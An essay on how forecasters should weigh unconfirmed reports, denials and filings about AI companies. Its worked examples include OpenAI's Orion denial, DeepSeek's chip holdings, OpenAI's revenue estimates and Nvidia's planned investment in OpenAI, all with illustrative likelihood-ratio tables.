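Accuracy also seemed to differ widely between outlets. Talking Biz News reports that, in the same research, Bloomberg News was right 80% of the time and the Los Angeles Times 16.7%. Both figures may rest on very few stories, since four correct out of five gives 80% and one out of six gives 16.7%. A simple safeguard is to add ten imaginary stories, with the average accuracy of 33%, to each outlet's record. If Bloomberg was right on four stories out of five, its estimate would fall to 49%. Ahern and Sosyura found that a newspaper's characteristics mattered less than those of the journalist and the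 article.

Records of how often technology leaks prove accurate are poorer. A website called AppleTrack used to score people who leaked Apple's plans by the share of their claims that came true, but a leaker can raise that share by sticking to safe predictions. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for leaks about AI labs.

Labs may also keep some true stories from becoming unconfirmed reports by announcing them before they leak. When OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share listing in June 2026, it announced the filing itself and explained, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). If labs often do this, the reports that stay unconfirmed will be less accurate than leaks as a whole.

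### What is a denial worth?

The likelihood ratio of a denial depends on its wording and on the penalty for lying. These figures are guesses and assume a company that risks little by lying.

| Response | If the report is true | If it is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to comment | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| Says the report "contains inaccuracies" | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Flatly denies the main claim | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

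A flat denial would lower a 65% forecast to 38%. If a heavy penalty for lying cut the chance of flatly denying a true report from 10% to 1%, the same denial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.03 and lower the forecast to 6%. By contrast, a complaint about "inaccuracies" can be true of almost any long article, even one whose main claim is right.

American securities law is one source of such penalties. In 1977 and 1978 the manufacturer Basic Incorporated falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a takeover. Shareholders who had sold too early sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that false statements about merger talks can break the law even before the companies have agreed on terms, but treated "no comment" as equivalent to silence.

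If a company declined to comment only when a merger rumour was true, its refusal would confirm the rumour. Companies therefore have good reason to say "no comment" to every merger rumour. A forecaster should check how a company usually responds before she reads anything into a refusal.

### OpenAI's denial about Orion

On 24 October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model code-named Orion by December. Sam Altman replied on social media, "fake news out of control". A spokesperson told TechCrunch, "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year".

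The spokesperson denied that Orion would be released in 2024 but didn't deny that it existed. In February 2025 Altman wrote that Orion had been the internal name for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February. The Verge was right about the model, but OpenAI didn't release it in the month the article gave. OpenAI may have changed its plans after the article appeared.

Suppose a forecaster had given a release by the end of 2024 a 30% chance, then raised it to 65% after The Verge's report. If she had treated the statement as a flat denial, she would have lowered her estimate to 38%. OpenAI released nothing under that name by December, so the lower estimate would have improved her Brier score from 0.42 to 0.15.

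The denial had a likelihood ratio of about 1 or slightly more on whether Orion existed, because a company has little reason to use the code name of a model that doesn't exist. Someone who took Altman's "fake news" as an answer to both questions would have been wrong about Orion's existence, which had more bearing on OpenAI's progress.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a capable, low-cost model. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, and Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to the claim. H100s are advanced Nvidia chips that American rules barred DeepSeek from buying.

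Wang didn't give a source. Two months earlier, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had posted that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" chips. The Hopper family includes the H100, but also the H800 and H20, weaker versions that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. If Wang's figure came from Patel, Wang added no evidence and turned Patel's estimate into a much more serious accusation.

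In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), SemiAnalysis said it believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, of which only about 10,000 were H100s. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model behind its January release, on 2,048 H800s. That doesn't contradict the larger number, because a company can have far more chips than it uses for one training run.

In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia would have faced awkward questions if the official was right, so its reply was weak evidence. The reply also covered only the chips DeepSeek had used, not all the chips it had.

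No public document has established the total. A forecaster could have assigned a fairly high probability to tens of thousands of Hopper chips of all kinds and a much lower one to 50,000 H100s, while expecting neither claim to be confirmed or refuted. The report was therefore a poor basis for a forecasting question, though it still mattered to anyone who wanted to know whether export controls were working.

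### OpenAI's $70 billion

Annualised revenue is usually one month's sales multiplied by 12. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August, about double the rate at the end of 2025. If it kept doubling about every seven and a half months, it would reach about $46 billion by the end of September.

In late September Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70 billion, which would have meant growth of about 75% in six weeks. On 8 October *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected Axios's figure to $50 billion, so the trend had given a better estimate than the leak. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen documents shared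 with OpenAI's backers that also put annualised revenue close to $50 billion.

The larger figure seems to have come from a different way of counting. Mills explains that if a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's sales the way Anthropic does, so that investors could compare the two companies.

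Sources disagree about who calculated the higher figure. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself had told investors at a separate event that the figure was approaching $70 billion. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) relays the Financial Times' explanation that the gap came from attempts by OpenAI's investors to calculate the figure. According to Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*, investors took $40 billion for August and added 70% growth. That gives $68 billion, the same figure CNBC had reported, though the match could be a coincidence.

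The accounting explanation works only if OpenAI leaves out much more than 16% of its partner sales. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners also kept 16% and OpenAI recorded the rest, a $20 billion gap would require $125 billion of partner sales, which is more than the whole $70 billion. Reuters says OpenAI leaves out sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and $20 billion of such sales would close the gap. If OpenAI does record most of its partner sales, the $70 billion was wrong even by Anthropic's method.

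In November OpenAI told investors that its revenue for July to September was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). This figure is harder to adjust, but the two articles count as little more than one report because each cites one unnamed person and both describe what OpenAI told its investors.

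On OpenAI's own accounting, the annualised $70 billion was almost certainly wrong. It would mean sales of $5.8 billion in September, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together. That is an annual pace of only $25 billion for those two months, but the August report had already put the pace above $40 billion. An annualised $50 billion in September would imply a pace of $35 billion in July and August, which is much closer to the August report.

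Growth also seems to have stopped for a while. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Someone who had treated the September figure as the start of a new trend would have made a larger error each month.

Even the $50 billion figure is unconfirmed, because OpenAI has published no accounts. It deserves more weight than the $70 billion figure because it comes from documents, agrees with the quarterly total and was unfavorable to OpenAI while the company was raising $30 billion or more. A prospectus would confirm or correct the figure, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

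### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters now ask a language model to read the news and give a probability, so the model also has to judge unconfirmed reports.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, with and without up to ten news extracts. They name "rumour overweighting" as one of the main ways news caused errors. In their example, a model was 85% confident that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. Given headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to 65% confidence that they would, and was wrong.

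Karkar and Chopra show that this error occurs, but they don't report how often. Their results also vary by model. On technology questions, news lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 68% to 52%, a difference of four questions out of 25. But GPT-5, the newest of the four models, got 99 of the 150 questions right with news and 94 without, and news didn't lower its accuracy in any subject. Newer models may handle rumours better still.

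*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared how far small language models and human forecasters moved their forecasts in response to news, using 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles. The models often moved in the right direction but by much too little, and sometimes they moved the wrong way.

The test's design may explain part of that shortfall. The human forecasts changed in response to everything that had happened since the question opened, while the models were given only one article. A model that judged the article perfectly would often have changed its forecast less than the crowd did. The human forecasts are also only a proxy for the right answer.

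The two studies are compatible. A forecaster can be too easily moved by headlines about what might happen and too slow to respond to what has happened, much as people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Neither study tested whether the models were doing this.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, September 2026) found that extra articles moved small models' forecasts by about the same amount whichever publisher was named. In the source model's terms, these systems used the same r for every publisher. Larger models may do better, but a forecaster who relies on a model should check where its evidence came from and apply her own discount for the source.

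### A log of unconfirmed reports

A forecaster who updates on an unconfirmed report can make the update easy to reverse by recording the exact claim, the original source, the likelihood ratio she used and a date by which she expects confirmation. If other outlets repeat the story, she adds them to the same entry.

The right date depends on the claim. A claim about a release date can be checked on that date, and quarterly revenue tends to reach investors, and then the press, within about six weeks of the quarter's end. Some claims, like the one about DeepSeek's chips, have no natural date, and she should mark them as undated so that she doesn't mistake years of silence for a refutation.

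A lack of confirmation is evidence against the other reports. Suppose true reports of some kind are confirmed by the date 70% of the time, and false ones seem to be confirmed 5% of the time. If the date passes without confirmation, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.95, or 0.32, which would lower a forecast of 65% to 37%.

If the outlet withdraws the report, the forecaster divides her odds by the ratio she recorded for it. She shouldn't return to her old forecast, because she may have learned other things since. Suppose a report with a ratio of 4.3 took her from 10% to about 33%, and unrelated news with a ratio of 1.5 then took her to 42%. Removing the report should bring her down to 14%. If the later news had only repeated the report, she would have to remove that as well and go back to 10%.

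A withdrawal is different from evidence that the claim is false. The hypothetical log below is for the claim that OpenAI's annualised revenue, by its own accounting, was at least $60 billion at the end of September. The ratios are guesses.

| News | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The trend up to August | | 10% |
| First report of nearly $70 billion | 4.3 | 33% |
| Other outlets report the same investor figures | 1 | 33% |
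| Axios corrects its report | 1/4.3 | 10% |
| Documents put the figure close to $50 billion | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Revenue for the quarter was $10 billion | 0.2 | 0.1% |

Someone who only cancelled the first report would have stopped at 10%, which is far too high given what the documents said.

People find this kind of reversal difficult. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a cupboard had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another possible cause. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined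 32 studies and found that, on average, corrections removed most but not all of the effect of false information.

These experiments tested people's inferences, not the probabilities they gave, so they don't show how many percentage points of an update a forecaster will fail to reverse. They do suggest that she should record what explains a false report as well as the fact that it was wrong. For example, the difference in accounting may explain the $70 billion.

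She also has to find out about the correction. In a report for the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, Silverman concluded that news websites put far more effort into spreading questionable claims than into checking or debunking them. Axios published its correction under a clear headline, but many sites that had repeated the $70 billion figure may never have updated their stories. This is another reason to set a date to look the claim up again.

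After a year or two, the forecaster can also use the log to calculate a base rate for unconfirmed reports about AI labs, which nobody has published. If she gave 40 reports an average probability of 50% and only 12 turned out to be true, she has been trusting such reports too much.

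## How would a forecaster have updated on the Nvidia and OpenAI letter of intent?

Forecasters usually have to combine unconfirmed reports with announcements, regulatory filings and denials to reach a single probability. Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI produced all four within about five months. On 22 September 2025 the companies announced a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems for OpenAI. NVIDIA (2025) wrote that it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use.

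Suppose a forecaster had asked that day, "Will Nvidia complete the announced investment of up to $100 billion in OpenAI on the announced terms?" Even a small investment would count as "up to" $100 billion, and without a deadline the question could stay open until the tenth gigawatt was running, which might take many years. She therefore counts the answer as yes only if the companies sign a binding agreement by 31 December 2026 that makes the full $100 billion available, in stages tied to gigawatts. Whether Nvidia would pay every stage is a separate question, which depends on how many data centres get built.

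### From 40% to 0.2%

The percentages in this table are illustrative judgements based only on what was public on the dates shown. The news in each row is assessed only among cases that fit the rows above it.

| News | Prior | Chance if yes | Chance if no | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025: letter of intent | 40% | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 19 November: filing shows no agreement yet | 50% | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |
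| 2 December: finance chief says there is still none | 42% | 92% | 99% | 0.93 | 41% |
| 29 January 2026: eight more weeks without a signature | 41% | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 34% |
| 30 January: press report that talks have stalled | 34% | 10% | 35% | 0.29 | 13% |
| 31 January: Huang denies a rift | 13% | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 14% |
| 1 February: Huang says "never a commitment" | 14% | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 4% |
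| 3 February: report of a $20 billion share purchase | 4% | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 2% |
| Late February: $30 billion share purchase instead | 2% | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 0.2% |

The 40% prior applies to a deal of this size when both companies are known to want it but have put nothing in writing. It is slightly higher than the share of merger rumours that led to a bid (33%), because both sides were willing.

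The letter is only modest evidence that the companies will reach an agreement. Some companies that will reach one skip the letter and announce a finished contract, so the chance of a letter if the answer is yes is 60% rather than nearly 100%. Companies that will never reach an agreement also have reasons to sign a letter. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, even though the letter didn't bind it to anything. On the day of the announcement, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Nvidia was "pledging" the money. A forecaster who took that word literally would have used too high a likelihood ratio.

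In its quarterly filing of 19 November, Nvidia told investors, "There is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements", as Newsio (2025) reported. This warning is very weak evidence, since a company's lawyers will add one to any unsigned deal. Nvidia gave a similar warning in its annual filing of 25 February 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), and then invested $30 billion. The missed timeline was more useful evidence in November, because the companies had hoped to settle the details "in the coming weeks" and had not done so after eight weeks. If 30% of deals that eventually get signed would have been signed by then, the chance of seeing no agreement in such a deal is 70%. Among deals that never get signed on these terms, perhaps 5% would already have turned into something smaller.

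On 2 December Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement", according to Fortune (2025). The statement was almost certainly true, because a finance chief who misleads investors risks legal penalties. But it covered only 13 days more than the filing did, so it moves the forecast by about one point.

The next row has no headline. It covers another eight weeks without a signature, which are as informative as the first eight. A forecaster who updated only on news stories would still have been at 41% when the Wall Street Journal reported on 30 January, from unnamed sources, that the talks had stalled.

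The formula for source reliability covers only whether the talks had stalled. Stalled talks can restart, so the table gives a 10% chance of such a report even if the answer is yes.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the report "nonsense", according to Rallies' *Huang Reaffirms $100B OpenAI Funding Commitment, Denies Deal Stall*. He also told reporters on 31 January that Nvidia would join OpenAI's current funding round and "invest a great deal of money", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). The denial gets a ratio of only 1.14 because OpenAI was a major customer, which gave Huang good reason to sound friendly whether or not the $100 billion plan was still going ahead.

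Huang's remarks the next day were much more informative. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026), he said "It was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would "invest one step at a time". The first part was already known, because a letter of intent isn't a commitment. The second part was new, because it meant Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately instead of following a schedule of payments per gigawatt. A chief executive about to sign the original deal would have had little reason to talk like this. A forecaster who read only the headline that Huang had reaffirmed the $100 billion would have updated in the wrong direction.

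Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) appeared two days later and also relied on unnamed sources. It was right about the kind of deal, but its amount was $10 billion too low. On 25 February Huang told investors that a partnership agreement was "close", according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Close To Partnership With OpenAI* (2026). That remark isn't in the table because he gave no terms. It fitted a $30 billion share purchase and a $100 billion plan about equally well, so its ratio was about 1.

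The last row is not zero, because a share purchase in February could have been the first instalment of a larger agreement later in the year.

### Which items overlap?

| Items | What they have in common | What the later item adds |
|---|---|---|
| The two companies' announcements and the press coverage that day | The letter of intent | Nothing |
| The November filing and Kress's statement | No signed agreement | Another 13 days |
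| The filing and "never a commitment" | The letter was not binding | Nvidia would decide round by round |
| Huang's promise to join the round, and the $20 billion and $30 billion reports | Nvidia would buy shares in the round | The amount, and that the purchase replaced the earlier plan |

The filing and Kress's statement are the easiest pair to double-count, because they came from different people on different dates. Judged alone, the news that no agreement existed on 2 December has a likelihood ratio of 0.68. If a forecaster had already updated on the filing and then applied that ratio, her estimate would have fallen to 34% instead of 41%, because she would have counted the first eight weeks without a signature twice. The two were closely connected, and Fortune itself pointed readers to the filing for clues to why the deal was unsigned.

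The Wall Street Journal's report and Huang's "never a commitment" remark are more independent as evidence than they seem. Huang was responding to the report, but he knew Nvidia's plans directly and spoke under his own name. His remark also made the report more credible, despite his comment about "nonsense".

### What Nvidia finally bought

Nvidia and SoftBank each invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Yahoo Finance Canada's *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value*. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion after it, so Nvidia bought about 3.6% of the company. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes this stake as the outcome of the letter of intent.

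Outsiders can partly check the payment against NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its holdings of shares and other securities without a public market grew by $21 billion in the three months to 26 April. That is less than $30 billion, but its holdings of publicly traded shares grew by another $17 billion, and some holdings may have moved from the first group to the second when companies listed. The accounts are consistent with a full payment but don't prove it.

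A forecaster who kept the question open after February also had to avoid counting Nvidia's August guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus as the investment described in the letter. The guarantee is worth up to $105 billion, more than the sum in the letter, but it covers parts of the lease and power payments and some of the site's residual value, as Lilly (2026) explains in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Nvidia also bought $1.5 billion of shares in the developer, SB Energy, not in OpenAI. These deals are not an investment in OpenAI on the terms of September 2025, and neither company seems to have announced one since.

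A correct "no" still leaves out how much Nvidia invested, which an investor would want to know. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI, so a forecaster who guessed $50 billion would have been closer than one who concluded from the stalled talks that Nvidia would invest nothing.

### A trusting reader and a sceptical one

Suppose two other readers, one trusting and one sceptical, follow the same news. The trusting reader starts at 60%, believes what executives say, doubts unnamed sources and expects a deal this large to take a long time to sign. The sceptical reader starts at 20%, thinks letters of intent are mostly publicity and treats each delay as a bad sign. Their ratios are illustrative too.

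| News | Trusting: ratio | Trusting: forecast | Sceptical: ratio | Sceptical: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | | 60% | | 20% |
| Letter of intent | 2 | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| November filing | 0.9 | 73% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Finance chief's statement | 1 | 73% | 0.9 | 14% |
| Eight more weeks | 0.9 | 71% | 0.6 | 9% |
| Report of stalled talks | 0.6 | 59% | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| Huang denies a rift | 1.5 | 69% | 1 | 1.4% |
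| "Never a commitment" | 0.5 | 52% | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| $20 billion report | 0.7 | 43% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| $30 billion purchase | 0.08 | 6% | 0.08 | 0.01% |

Their forecasts converged only in late February, when the $30 billion purchase brought them within six points of each other. The gap was widest, at about 67 points, just after Huang's denial, because one forecaster believed him and the other ignored him. Both used the same ratio for the purchase because the completed deal left them little reason to disagree about whom to trust.

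The two readers moved further apart in odds, with the trusting reader's odds going from 6 times the sceptic's at the start to about 500 times at the end. The difference would matter if someone offered them a bet at 50 to 1, because only the trusting reader should bet on yes.

In early December 2025 the trusting reader's forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.53, the middle reader's 0.17 and the sceptic's 0.02. These scores don't show that sceptics forecast better. This deal is well known because the $100 billion plan fell through, and letters of intent that become contracts get much less attention. Anyone who chooses the ratios afterwards also knows which way they should move the forecast.

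That knowledge affects the size of the updates more than their direction. If the report of stalled talks and "never a commitment" each had a ratio of 0.5, the middle forecast on 1 February would have been 13% instead of 4%. The case illustrates the method but can't prove that it works. To test it, forecasters would have to take every large letter of intent that AI companies signed in a given year, record the ratios before anyone knew the outcomes, and score all of them.

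### The same news and the first gigawatt

The letter also set a target of the second half of 2026 for the first gigawatt, which would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware. Suppose the forecaster also asked, "Will OpenAI have at least 1 GW of the planned Nvidia systems running by the end of 2026?" She takes "planned" to mean Vera Rubin, and starts at 10% because large sites are often late and the hardware was not yet on sale. These numbers are again illustrative.

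| News | Chance if yes | Chance if no | Ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter sets the target | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| No signed agreement by 29 January | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 17% |
| Report of stalled talks | 30% | 35% | 0.86 | 15% |
| "Never a commitment" | 40% | 40% | 1 | 15% |
| $30 billion purchase | 60% | 55% | 1.09 | 16% |
| June: Vera Rubin will reach OpenAI in the autumn | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 7% |
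| 20 November: racks at a Texas site still weeks from handover | 3% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Between the letter and the end of February, the odds of the $100 billion agreement fell by a factor of almost 600, while the odds of having a gigawatt of capacity in operation fell by about an eighth.

The gigawatt barely depended on the agreement because OpenAI can use Nvidia's chips without Nvidia's money. Much of its computing comes from Oracle, which finances the sites and rents them to OpenAI. Oracle raised $20 billion in November, half in shares and half in debt, and said its OpenAI contract was fully funded, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Even under the agreement, Nvidia would have paid as each gigawatt was deployed, so someone else had to cover most of the early costs.

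A forecaster would have updated on deliveries and construction. In June, Tech Times wrote that Vera Rubin would ship to OpenAI in the autumn, which left a few months at most to install a gigawatt. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems to all its customers in the quarter to 25 October. Wachter and Wachter cite a cost of $10 billion to $40 billion for a gigawatt of AI capacity, so one gigawatt would have required between half and twice that quarter's sales. Nvidia's largest customers needed about a month to bring the systems into production, so racks that arrived in December would mostly have been too late.

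CNA also reports that, on 20 November, Oracle said the handover of Vera Rubin racks in Shackelford County, Texas, was on track for "the coming weeks". Reaching a gigawatt would take about eight of the ten buildings planned there, but by April work had started on only one.

At the start of December 2026 the question was therefore still open, but the answer was almost certainly no. Two claims could mislead someone who checked it quickly. In April OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of US computing capacity, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* describes 3 of those gigawatts only as "contracted" in the previous 90 days. OpenAI's campus in Abilene is nearly complete, but according to Nvidia its cluster of more than 100,000 chips uses Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. Those chips would have brought OpenAI much closer to a yes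 if the question had counted any Nvidia system.
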